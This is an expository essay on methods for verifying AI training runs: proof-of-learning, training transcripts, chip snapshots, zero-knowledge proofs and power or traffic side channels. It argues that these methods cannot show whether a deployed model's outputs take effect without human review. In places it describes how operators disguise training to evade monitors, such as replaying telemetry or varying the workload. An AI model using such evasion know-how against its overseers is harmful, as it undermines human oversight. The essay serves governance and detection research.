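# Why methods for verifying AI training runs do not verify how models are deployed

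## Training a model and deploying it: what there is to verify

In AI verification, an outside party checks what a developer or operator claims about an AI system. The word "verification" comes from arms control, where inspectors collect and weigh information to judge whether a state is keeping a treaty. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) used it in that sense for rules on military AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* applies it more widely, to claims about how AI systems are developed and used, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the uses of a model after its release.

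Several proposed verification methods deal with training, the process that produces a model. They let an outsider repeat part of the process, inspect its stored records, recognise the finished model by its traits, or read a signed statement of its origin. Some proposed rules, however, govern which decisions an organisation may delegate to an AI system, where delegating means handing over all or part of the authority to decide. Mittelsteadt mentions proposals to keep a human in the loop whenever a weapon uses force, and a legislature might want a similar guarantee for prison sentences, loans or welfare payments. How far evidence about training can help to check such rules depends on what a model consists of and what changes when someone deploys it.

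### From the weights to a deployed model

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. The program converts input text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, using the weights as multipliers, and produces a probability for each possible next word. With different weights, the same program would give different answers.

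A model's weights start out as random numbers, and a training run adjusts them. The training program runs the current model on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all these changes at once. A large run repeats these steps many thousands of times, each time with the next batch. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a proposal for checking compliance with treaties, call AI development large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. During a run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, in case a machine fails or a later stage turns out worse than an earlier one. A company can later start another run from the finished weights, for example to adapt a general model to medical language. Practitioners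 call this fine-tuning, and it is also a training run because it changes the weights.

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. It normally leaves the weights unchanged, so even after a million requests the weights file is identical to the one training produced. Training and inference can also use different hardware. Mittelsteadt advises inspectors checking whether a drone contains AI to look for inference chips, since those run the AI once the drone is in service.

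Deployment means putting the model to use in a particular setting. Whoever deploys the model writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, and sets how random the model's word choices are and how long it may reason before it answers. They also connect it to tools such as a search engine or a payments database, decide which ones it may use, and decide which actions need a person's approval. Together these settings form the deployment configuration. They are normally stored outside the weights file, and an administrator can change them in an afternoon without a new training run. The setting also includes an organisation with its own staff, deadlines and legal powers.

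The organisation that deploys a model may have had no part in training it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run those models in a configuration they choose. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, calls sufficiently powerful models released this way "open foundation models".

### Who proves, who checks, and with what tools

A check involves a Prover, who must show compliance with a rule, and a Verifier, who checks it. Baker and colleagues borrow these terms from computer security. The Prover may be a company or, under a treaty, a government responsible for the companies on its territory. The Verifier may be a public authority or an independent body. The Verifier has reason to suspect cheating and would like to see everything, but the Prover would like to show as little as possible because its machines hold valuable model weights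 and customers' data. Cryptography can resolve part of this conflict.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a fixed, public procedure computes from a file of any length. Mittelsteadt's example is the Book of Genesis in the King James Version, 39,808 words, which the widely used SHA-256 procedure condenses to 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change in the file gives a wholly different one, and in practice nobody can recover the file from its hash or construct a second file that shares it. An inspector who has kept the hash of a model's weights can therefore check years later whether the Prover still has the same file, without ever having held a copy of the weights. (Somebody trustworthy does have to compute the new hash.)

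A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this message, though the message may still be false. The signer computes the signature from the message and a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Baker and colleagues describe chips with a built-in private key that their owner cannot read, so that the chip's system software can sign messages. An attestation is a signed statement that particular code, weights or settings are loaded.

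A zero-knowledge proof convinces a Verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind Verifier holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. The Prover wants to show that the balls differ without revealing which is red. The Verifier hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the Prover whether he swapped them. A Prover who sees no difference would guess right half the time, so the chance of twenty right answers in a row would be about one in a million. In AI, the statement might be that the weights with a particular published hash produced a particular output from a particular input, and the proof would keep the weights secret.

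### Three kinds of claim

A Prover may make claims about how a model was made, which model is running, or what authority its outputs have. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists deployment separately from data, computing power and models as something to verify. For rules on delegation, it matters just as much to distinguish, within deployment, between which model is running and what authority its outputs have.

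A developer might claim that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computation, or that it included no data on dangerous pathogens. Both claims are about how the model's weights were produced, and the evidence for them consists of data, code, checkpoints and records of what the chips did.

By contrast, an operator may claim that its customers' answers come from the model a regulator tested, not a cheaper or altered substitute. This claim is about computations during deployment, and it can cover the model's configuration as well as its weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives three examples of what a verifier might want to check about a deployment: that the model passed the required checks on its training or evaluation, that safeguards against certain uses were in place, and that automated oversight covered the model's behaviour. All three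 concern models and software, and a machine could in principle record them.

Finally, an agency may claim that its model only gives advice and that its staff decide. This claim is about what happens to an output after the chips produce it: whether a person weighs it, whether it waits for approval, or whether it takes effect by itself. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists "The deployed agent is the one we documented" and "A person approves every external transmission" among operators' common statements, and requires different evidence for each. For the first, an auditor matches the identifiers of the model, tools and controls in the operating records against the documented ones. For the second, the auditor needs, for every transmission, a permission that a person granted beforehand and that covers its contents.

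A rule that limits delegation governs who has the authority to make a decision. If a statute allows only an official to refuse a benefit, for example, a Verifier checking whether an agency complies has to find out who or what made the refusals final. Broad facts about use are not enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests verifying whether an AI system serves a particular industry, such as healthcare or finance, but that would not distinguish a hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters from one that lets the model decide which patients to discharge.

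Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's authority does not follow from its ability, which would mean that a Verifier cannot infer from a model's capability how much it decides. They describe five designs for an agent with the same model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). At the lowest level, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for search terms and summaries. At the highest, the agent delivers the finished report, and the user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. These designs are sketches, but people have built similar systems. For *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), researchers ran three versions of a system that recognises medication and logs its intake. One waited for the user's confirmation before recording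 anything, one recorded automatically and offered an undo button, and one handled both recognition and logging with minimal user involvement.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) make the same distinction for companies in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare an AI agent with an employee who could do a task alone but still has to ask first. Their framework has five levels for what an agent can do and five for what it may do. Ability limits permission, so evidence about a model's abilities would have some bearing on its authority. But this limit applies only in organisations that follow the framework. A careless organisation can still let a poor model make final decisions.

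Inspectors may still be able to check what authority an AI system has been given. Mittelsteadt's proposal for military drones is designed to do this, and it almost entirely ignores how the AI was made. Inspectors would treat most of the drone as a sealed box that may well contain AI. They would open only the subsystem that releases weapons and trace where its instructions can come from. If every path leads back to a human source, the drone complies, whatever is in the box. If any path leads into the box, the inspectors cannot certify the drone. The method works only if engineers have built the weapon-release function as a separable part, and Mittelsteadt concedes that many current systems would need redesigning.

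Baker and colleagues instead consider only rules that can be expressed as measurable properties of models, data and code, and they count the inputs and outputs of deployed models as data. Translating policy goals into such properties is, they say, an open problem, and it accounts for most of the effort in verifying a rule on delegation.

### Two offices of a benefits agency

A hypothetical agency pays disability benefits through local offices. Offices A and B use the same model, with the same weights, system prompt and sampling settings. They also work on the same files, each with an application form, medical letters and proof of income. Real offices would have different files, but using the same ones here keeps everything equal until the model has answered. For each file, the model drafts a decision to grant or refuse the benefit, with an amount and a paragraph of reasons.

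In office A, an official reads the draft and then decides the case. The official may adopt, change or discard the draft. The agency sends no payment or refusal until the official has entered a decision.

In office B the draft goes onto a list that the officials can consult. If one of them objects within the time allowed, an official takes over the case. Otherwise the model's answer takes effect, and either the payments begin or the applicant receives a refusal.

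This difference appears in a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 and that Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves", which is close to office A, although an official there does more than approve. At level six, the human has "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", as in office B. Shneiderman finds the scale misleading because it equates more automation with less human control, and he wants designers to vary the two separately.

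Anyone who builds a verification system has to worry about Provers forging records, owners tampering with chips, and weaknesses in the cryptography. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer "post-quantum" standards from the US standards institute NIST, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected, and both companies are hurrying to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. Such failures don't affect what a successful check would show, which is the question here. We therefore assume that every method works perfectly: no forged record passes, nobody breaks a signature, and every honest Prover gets a clean result. For each method, we ask whether a Verifier with a clean result could tell office A from office B.

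## Proof-of-learning: repeating parts of the training

A developer who claims to have trained a model can support the claim by letting a Verifier repeat some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted to settle which of two parties claiming the same model had stolen it, and to let a developer check that outside workers hired for part of a training run had done it correctly. Proposals for inspecting AI chips have since borrowed the idea. Jia and colleagues deliberately left out inference because it takes much less computation than training and other ways of checking it already existed.

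### What the Prover logs and what the Verifier repeats

At step t of a training run, the program takes the current weights W_t and a batch of examples and computes new weights:

W_(t+1) = W_t − η · g_t

The gradient g_t is how fast the error on this batch grows as each weight increases. The learning rate η is a small number that scales how far the weights move. Anyone who has W_t, the batch and the settings can compute W_(t+1). Going backwards is harder. Jia and colleagues conjecture that a thief who has only the finished weights would need at least as much computation to recover the earlier weights as training took.

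The Prover keeps a log of this path. Formally, a proof-of-learning consists of four lists, ordered by training step, P = (W, I, H, A):

- W contains the weights, which the Prover saves every k steps.
- I contains the numbers of the examples in each batch, and so the order of the data.
- H contains a hash of each batch.
- A contains everything else that the calculation needs, such as the learning rate, the model's architecture and the exact update formula.

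The proof is valid if all four lists are well formed and a Verifier could reconstruct the whole run from them. The Prover encrypts the proof so that only the Verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, which stops a copycat from claiming to have published first. The hashes let the Prover keep the training data private until the Verifier asks for a particular batch, and prevent the Prover from swapping in different data then.

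The Verifier begins with the first checkpoint. If the Prover claims to have started from random weights, the Verifier uses a statistical test to compare them with the distribution that the Prover named. The test is sensitive enough that, in the experiments, the weights failed it after an average of seven training steps for one network and a single step for the other, when both networks were still barely better than guessing. If the run started from an existing model, as in fine-tuning, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to a random start.

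Next, the Verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. In every epoch (one pass through the training data) the Verifier picks the segments with the largest movements, since honest steps tend to be small and a gap in a made-up log tends to look like a jump. For each of these segments, the Verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, fetches the batches, checks their hashes and repeats the k steps. The segment passes if

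d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ stands for the repeated weights, W for the logged ones, and δ for a tolerance fixed in advance. The distance d can be the ordinary Euclidean one: subtract each logged weight from its repeated counterpart, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

A model that multiplies its input by a single weight is enough to show the procedure. The Prover trains it for six steps, with one example per step and a learning rate of 0.1, and saves the weight at the start and after every second step. The log contains four checkpoints: 0.50, 1.65, 2.20 and 2.56. The weight moved by 1.15 in the first segment, 0.55 in the second and 0.36 in the third, so the Verifier repeats the first, where it moved most. According to the log, the examples in that segment were an input of 1 with a desired output of 3, then an input of 2 with a desired output of 6. For this model, each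 step adds 0.1 × input × (desired output − actual output) to the weight. The first step gives 0.50 + 0.1 × 1 × (3 − 0.50) = 0.75, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.1 × 2 × (6 − 1.50) = 1.65, which matches the log. With a tolerance of 0.01, the segment would still have passed if the Verifier's machine had produced 1.6501. If the Prover had written 1.80 into the log instead of the true weight, the gap of 0.15 would have exceeded the tolerance and the segment would have failed.

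### Why the repeated weights do not match exactly

The tolerance is there because computers round numbers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, explains that rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine that keeps only three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between chip types and sometimes between two runs on the same chip. In training, each small difference also feeds into the next step.

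Jia and colleagues measured how quickly these differences build up. They trained two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, divided into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Each run lasted 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390 steps). They then repeated the training with the same starting weights, batches and settings. They compared the resulting differences with the distance between two models that had started from different random weights and seen the data in a different order.

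On CIFAR-10, repeating one step at a time produced a gap of at most about 0.001 of the yardstick. Repeating the whole run produced a gap of about 0.96 of the yardstick, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Even an honest Prover could not have reproduced its own model from the beginning. The Verifier therefore has to repeat short segments, each starting from a logged checkpoint, and set δ above the largest gap that honest repetition produces and well below the yardstick.

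Software settings that force the chip to add numbers in a fixed order reduced the gap for the whole run only to about 0.57. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Saving a checkpoint once per epoch, which many developers do anyway, gave a smaller gap without either drawback.

Shorter segments reduce the Verifier's work but require the Prover to store more checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 12 steps and one repeated segment per epoch, the Verifier would repeat 2,400 of the 78,000 steps, about 3%. The Prover would have to store 6,500 copies of the weights. That is manageable for a small image network, but a language model with 100 gigabytes of weights would require 650 terabytes.

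Researchers have since shown that forged proofs can pass the check, as Reuel and colleagues report.

### Cheats who count the cost

Much of the later work changes how the Verifier chooses segments or what kind of cheating the method has to stop. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every cheat. They consider a blockchain, a shared ledger without a central operator, that pays participants for training models.

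The ledger first assigns the Prover a random seed, a number from which the training program derives all its random choices, including the order of the data. The Prover trains in stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each one. Once the Prover has published the hashes, the Verifier picks some stages at random, asks for the weights before and after each, and repeats them. Because the seed fixes the random choices, the result should match the hash exactly. Rounding can still differ between machines, so Zhao and colleagues suggest high numerical precision and a tolerance too small for a cheating Prover to exploit. *SEDULity* (2025), another blockchain scheme, also has verifiers repeat randomly chosen stages and compare hashes.

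A few checks can be enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that honest training costs the Prover 100 and earns 200, for a profit of 100. A Prover who fakes a tenth of the stages spends only 90. But if the Verifier checks ten stages at random, the chance that all ten are honest is about 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. The expected payment falls to 70, so the cheat loses 20 on average, even without a fine. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of checks needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. If cheats are fined, the number need not grow at all.

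By the same logic, if nobody cheats, a Verifier who wants to save money will report success without checking anything. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the Prover train some stages with a different, permitted seed and keep secret which ones, and the Verifier earns a reward for each that it finds. They tested the scheme on two image-recognition tasks with 1,000 stages each. Every attack that falsified all the stages failed, even when each Verifier checked only one stage. Some attacks that falsified only part of the run succeeded, depending on how many stages the Verifiers checked.

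It is less clear how much this helps with a treaty. The proof assumes that the Prover cheats to save computing costs, but a government that hides a training run for military reasons may not care about the costs or the fine.

Random checks are also useful without payments. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies them to scientific research. The Verifier draws the segments only after the scientist has committed to the checkpoints. If a Prover has fabricated a share s of the segments and the Verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching a fabricated one is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. With a fifth of the segments fabricated and ten repeated, that is 89%. The method wrongly rejected 0 to 4.4% of honest runs. But the networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because the Verifier also trained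 a model for comparison.

Reuel and colleagues called it an open challenge to keep such methods practical for the largest models. Lengthening the segments reduces the burden because the Prover has less evidence to store, but it also makes the checks coarser. *OVIG* (2026) treats segment length as an adjustable setting. The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) computes a condensed record of the weights after every update, chains these records with signatures, and repeats only an occasional step in full. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the 2-billion-weight reference run, it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. It can also check whether a particular text was among the training data. Two billion weights is still small for a language model, but it is several thousand times the size of the networks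 in *SciCheck*.

### Proving without showing

In Jia and colleagues' method, the Verifier sees some of the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid this. The Prover would translate the training run into a huge system of equations and prove that it has a solution, without revealing the solution. The equations have to cover how each step computed the model's outputs, computed the gradient, and updated the weights. Allen and colleagues consider this substantially harder than proving a single inference, because a training run is long, each step depends on the one before, and many choices are random.

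*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists how long earlier systems take to produce proofs. One of the first takes ten minutes for a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about a thousand weights. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs almost fifteen minutes for a single training step of an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years to prove.

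Their own method, from October 2026, escapes this cost by leaving the training path out of the proof. It certifies how the finished checkpoint performs on a test. The Verifier first decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The Prover then commits to the weights by sending a value that fixes them without revealing them. Only after this does the Verifier choose the test texts, so the Prover cannot adapt the weights to the test. The Prover runs the model on the texts and proves the statement

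v = L(f_θ(S))

where θ stands for the committed weights, S for the texts, f_θ(S) for the model's outputs on them, L for the measure and v for the score. The usual measure is based on how much probability the model gives to each word that actually comes next. The Verifier could instead compare the scores on texts about two groups of people, or test the model on requests it ought to refuse.

Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one AI chip for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Checking it takes less than half a second. The test text is 512 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the four smaller models, but the Prover has to do this only once per checkpoint. These figures are sums of separate timings of the main operations, run on synthetic numbers with the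 dimensions of the real models, not timings of one complete proof.

The proof is fast because it covers a single pass through the model, however many training steps there were, but for the same reason it contains no evidence about those steps. A developer who used forbidden data or too much computing power could still get a valid certificate. The certificate does establish something about inference, but only on texts that the Verifier picked for a test. The score depends on the weights and the texts, so the benefits agency's offices A and B, which use the same model, would receive the same score. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee that a model is fit for a particular use.

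### What a query leaves behind in the weights

Suppose that the benefits agency trained its model itself and has a flawless proof-of-learning, so the Verifier can repeat every step. The Verifier then knows which data, settings and computations produced the weights, and can compare hashes to confirm that both offices have those weights. The proof is therefore the same for office A, where an official decides each case, and for office B, where the model's draft takes effect unless someone objects.

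Proof-of-learning uses changes in the weights as evidence, and answering a query normally doesn't change them. Even with two different models, the Verifier could not tell from the weights and their history whether office B has refused anyone, let alone whether an official looked at the case. An operator could log queries and answers and let a Verifier re-run some of them, but it would have to make that record while the model is in use.

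The training data may give a hint of the purpose. If the agency fine-tuned the model on thousands of old benefit decisions, it presumably wanted the model to draft new ones. But the model drafts new decisions in both offices.

Models that keep learning while in use are a possible exception, but only if the learning changes their weights. Reuel and colleagues point out that products such as ChatGPT consist of several models and components, including input and output filters, and that these change throughout the product's life. Replacing a filter doesn't change the model's weights, and neither does storing notes on past cases in a database for the model to retrieve later.

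Suppose the agency runs a short training run every night on the cases it closed that day, with the applicant's file as the input and the final decision as the desired output. Each run is training, so Jia and colleagues' method applies to it without modification. The log contains the day's files in order, their hashes, and the weights before and after. From it, the Verifier can learn which cases the agency closed that day and how they were decided, which is information about use that a frozen model would not provide.

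The Verifier still cannot tell from the log who decided. In office A, an official reads a draft refusal, agrees with it and enters it. In office B, the same draft becomes final because nobody objected in time. Both offices then train on the same file with the same refusal and end up with the same weights, apart from rounding. If the agency trained only on cases where an official overruled the draft, the Verifier could count the corrections, but a low count could mean either that the drafts were good or that nobody was reading them.

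The agency could also add a field to each training example stating who made the decision. The Verifier could repeat the update to confirm that the training program had used this field. But repeating more of the training would not show whether the official named in the field had ever opened the file, because that depends on what happened in the office.

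## Training transcripts and chip inspection

Proof-of-learning can confirm that a training run took place as the Prover describes it. But a Prover who wants to break a rule could describe one run truthfully and keep quiet about another. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find the run that nobody mentioned, which is to account for the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

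Shavit cites nuclear inspection as a precedent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries keep to the permitted use. Likewise, the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending only on the code and data.

The Prover in this scheme is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that would gain by cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. A Prover that openly refuses to cooperate no longer appears compliant. Shavit wants the scheme to withstand even a government's professional hackers.

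### Snapshots, transcripts and a register of chips

A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into pieces called shards and spread these over many chips. Every chip in a training run therefore holds part of the current weights. Shavit wants each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, to pause the chip at random moments, copy its shard to the operator's storage and compute the shard's hash. The firmware then either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a Prover who knew them in advance could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. In Shavit's calculations, each chip takes such a snapshot once every ten days on average.

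The Verifier can learn nothing from a hash alone, so the Prover has to explain each snapshot with a training transcript, {M, D, W}. M is the settings, including the random seed; D is the training data in order; and W is the checkpoints. The transcript contains much the same information as a proof-of-learning log, and the Verifier checks it in the same way, by rerunning selected segments of the training. The weights from the rerun also have to contain the shard that the chip logged. A shard consists of millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs would practically never produce the same one.

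To protect trade secrets, the Prover at first submits only hashes of the transcript. Later it brings the files to a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The cluster reruns the segments and reports only whether the checks succeeded.

Forgery is a harder problem here than in a dispute over a stolen model. A thief does not know how the model was trained, but a government that trained a forbidden model knows the full history and might spend more on inventing a false one than it spent on the training. Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, "Proof-of-Training-Transcript". The Verifier's procedure should almost always accept true transcripts and should finish within a set time J. Producing an acceptable transcript with substantially different data or settings should take any forger at least a time F, which should be as long as possible.

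Nobody had such a procedure in 2023, and Shavit offers only partial defences. If every run must start from random weights generated from a short seed, a Prover cannot pass off one long run as several short ones. A Prover could also be required to commit to its data and settings before the run, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will log. The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

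With a true transcript, the Verifier can check a wide range of rules. These may limit the total computation, the kind of data (for example, code that exploits security holes), the share of training steps that use a particular method, or the finished model's scores on agreed tests. Rules can also combine these limits, for example by requiring a model with more than a certain amount of training in writing code to stay below a certain score. A government could use such rules to require reports on large runs, approval for the riskiest ones, or additional safety training. Shavit suggests that approval might also depend on a developer's willingness to comply with later regulations on the model's use, but the transcript would provide no evidence of whether the developer then complied.

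This works only if the Verifier knows where the chips are. Shavit proposes a register that records who holds each chip, from the factory to the final owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, compare their serial numbers with the register, read out the hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner with unlimited time and access can probably defeat a chip's electronic security, but most ways of doing so leave physical damage.

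### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run and logged a snapshot of it. The number of chips to sample in each monitoring period is

s ≥ (log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)) · (T_m / T)

where

q = (H / (a · T · C)) · (1 − e^(−f · T_m))

Here p is the chance of detection that the Verifier wants, T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days, and T is the length of the run. H is the size of the run in arithmetic operations, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, and C is the number of chips the Prover owns. The run therefore needs H / (a · T) chips, and dividing by C gives the share of the Prover's chips that it uses. The last factor is the chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot in a monitoring period if it takes f snapshots a day on average. So q is the chance that a randomly drawn chip provides the evidence.

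Shavit projects that training a model with a trillion weights would take 1.27 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day at full speed, so the run would take 1.47 million chip-days, or about 4,030 chips for a year. If the Prover owns 10 million of these chips, about one in 2,500 takes part. If each participating chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of them will have logged at least one in a 30-day monitoring period. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run is then about 0.00038. To have a 90% chance of detecting the run over the year, inspectors would have to examine about 495 chips every 30 days, or 6,020 in total, which is 0.06% of the stock.

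If rules apply only to runs above H, a snapshot from before a run reached H is not evidence of a violation, because the Prover could have stopped there. The calculation therefore covers runs that reach at least twice H. To catch runs at the threshold itself, a Verifier has to set H to half the threshold in the formula and inspect about twice as many chips.

Larger runs are easier to detect because they leave evidence on more chips. To find a run as small as that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among the same 10 million chips, inspectors would need 2.43 million samples a year. The Prover gains little by changing the run's duration. If it uses a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, each sample is a tenth as likely to be a chip used in the run, but inspectors can take ten times as many samples before the run ends. Shavit found that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the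 chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed. To find runs of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a worldwide agency would need to take roughly 232,000 chip samples a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the agency would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

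These numbers will change as algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. If that continues and the stock of chips stays the same, the number of inspections needed rises from 6,020 to about 18,000 after one year and 54,000 after two. Shavit argues, however, that the runs of greatest concern may be those at the frontier, which keep growing.

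### Why Shavit stops at training

A forbidden training run needs thousands of closely linked chips for months, but the resulting weights are just a file. Shavit says that anyone who has the weights can copy them undetectably, and that they can then run on consumer graphics cards, because inference needs far less communication between chips. Enforcing rules on use through the hardware would mean policing what people do on their personal computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit therefore aims the scheme at whether and how the most dangerous models are created.

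The method also cannot cover small training runs, including the fine-tuning of an existing large model, or many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold before 2023, which lack the necessary security features. Some newer chips would have to remain exempt because they do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell that work from training.

A benefits agency that adapts a published model would probably fall outside the scheme. But suppose every chip it uses is registered and faithfully logs snapshots, including during inference, a possibility Shavit mentions in a footnote. The Verifier could then work out which model was on which chips and, from the number of snapshots, roughly how long it was there. That is more than a proof-of-learning provides, and it might expose a model the agency had not declared. But offices A and B run the same model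 on the same files, so their logs would show the same weights and the same amount of chip time, even though an official decides each case in one office and the draft takes effect by default in the other.

### Telling training from inference by power and traffic

Transcripts require the Prover to bring its code, data and weights to a shared cluster, and a government may regard these as state secrets. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of catastrophic risks from AI, looked for checks that need less access. One option is to measure a chip's power draw or network traffic from the outside and infer what kind of work the chip is doing.

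Verification is difficult because the Prover can run any code it likes. Scher and Thiergart give the example of training that uses 40% of a chip's capacity while inference uses 20%. A Prover could slow its training down to 20% to match inference, which would make the run take twice as long. A government might accept that delay even if a company did not.

They therefore suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code. While the operator runs an approved job, such as inference with a particular model on 128 chips, inspectors read the code and record the chips' power draw and traffic as the job's signature. Afterwards, they compare new measurements with the signature and return to the code only if the two diverge. The Prover then has to imitate a specific pattern recorded on its own machines, which is harder than producing measurements that roughly resemble inference.

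In 2024 this was mostly conjecture, because earlier successes in classifying chips' workloads had not involved operators who tried to deceive. Several measurements followed in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that ordinary Nvidia chips provide once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. Their detector was right 98.2% of the time on average across twenty ways of disguising training, but only 42.6% of the time against the hardest one. Software that the operator controls reports these readings, so a Prover could replay old ones.

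Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power draw when the chip writes the new weights. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step, which inference does not include.

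They then tried to hide training in four ways, and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. The classifier recognised three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It missed the fourth, which mixed a lot of inference with brief updates to a small set of added weights, in 12 to 52% of recordings. A rule that looks for the dip raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) continues this work, again with an H200.

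Attaching a probe to every chip in a data centre would be impractical, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a single meter on the building's supply could detect training. In a large run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results together, about once a second, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall in step. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each step. Runs disguised this way escaped detection for a whole day 13% of the time, but in a test with a small model, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

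These figures come from a model of a data centre's power draw, and the part that represents inference had not been checked against real measurements. The meter also detects a rhythm regardless of its cause. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers working through a large batch of queries may produce a similar rhythm, so an honest operator could come under suspicion. An operator could also flatten the rhythm with a large energy store, unless the Verifier puts a second meter behind the store.

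Instead of classifying the traffic between chips, inspectors could restrict it. Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on groups of 128 chips. In ordinary training, each group has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. For inference it receives text, at most about 85 kilobytes a second. Even if cleverer methods cut the training traffic ten-thousandfold, 13 megabytes a second would remain. A limit of 125 kilobytes would therefore let the text through and slow training down about a hundredfold. (At that speed, loading the model in the first place would take 75 days, so a switch would have to open a faster connection every so often.)

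Even if one of these methods separated training from inference perfectly, the Verifier would know that a chip is answering queries, but not what they are about. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same signature whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. They count this as an advantage because inspectors can record the signature on harmless questions and never need to see the sensitive ones.

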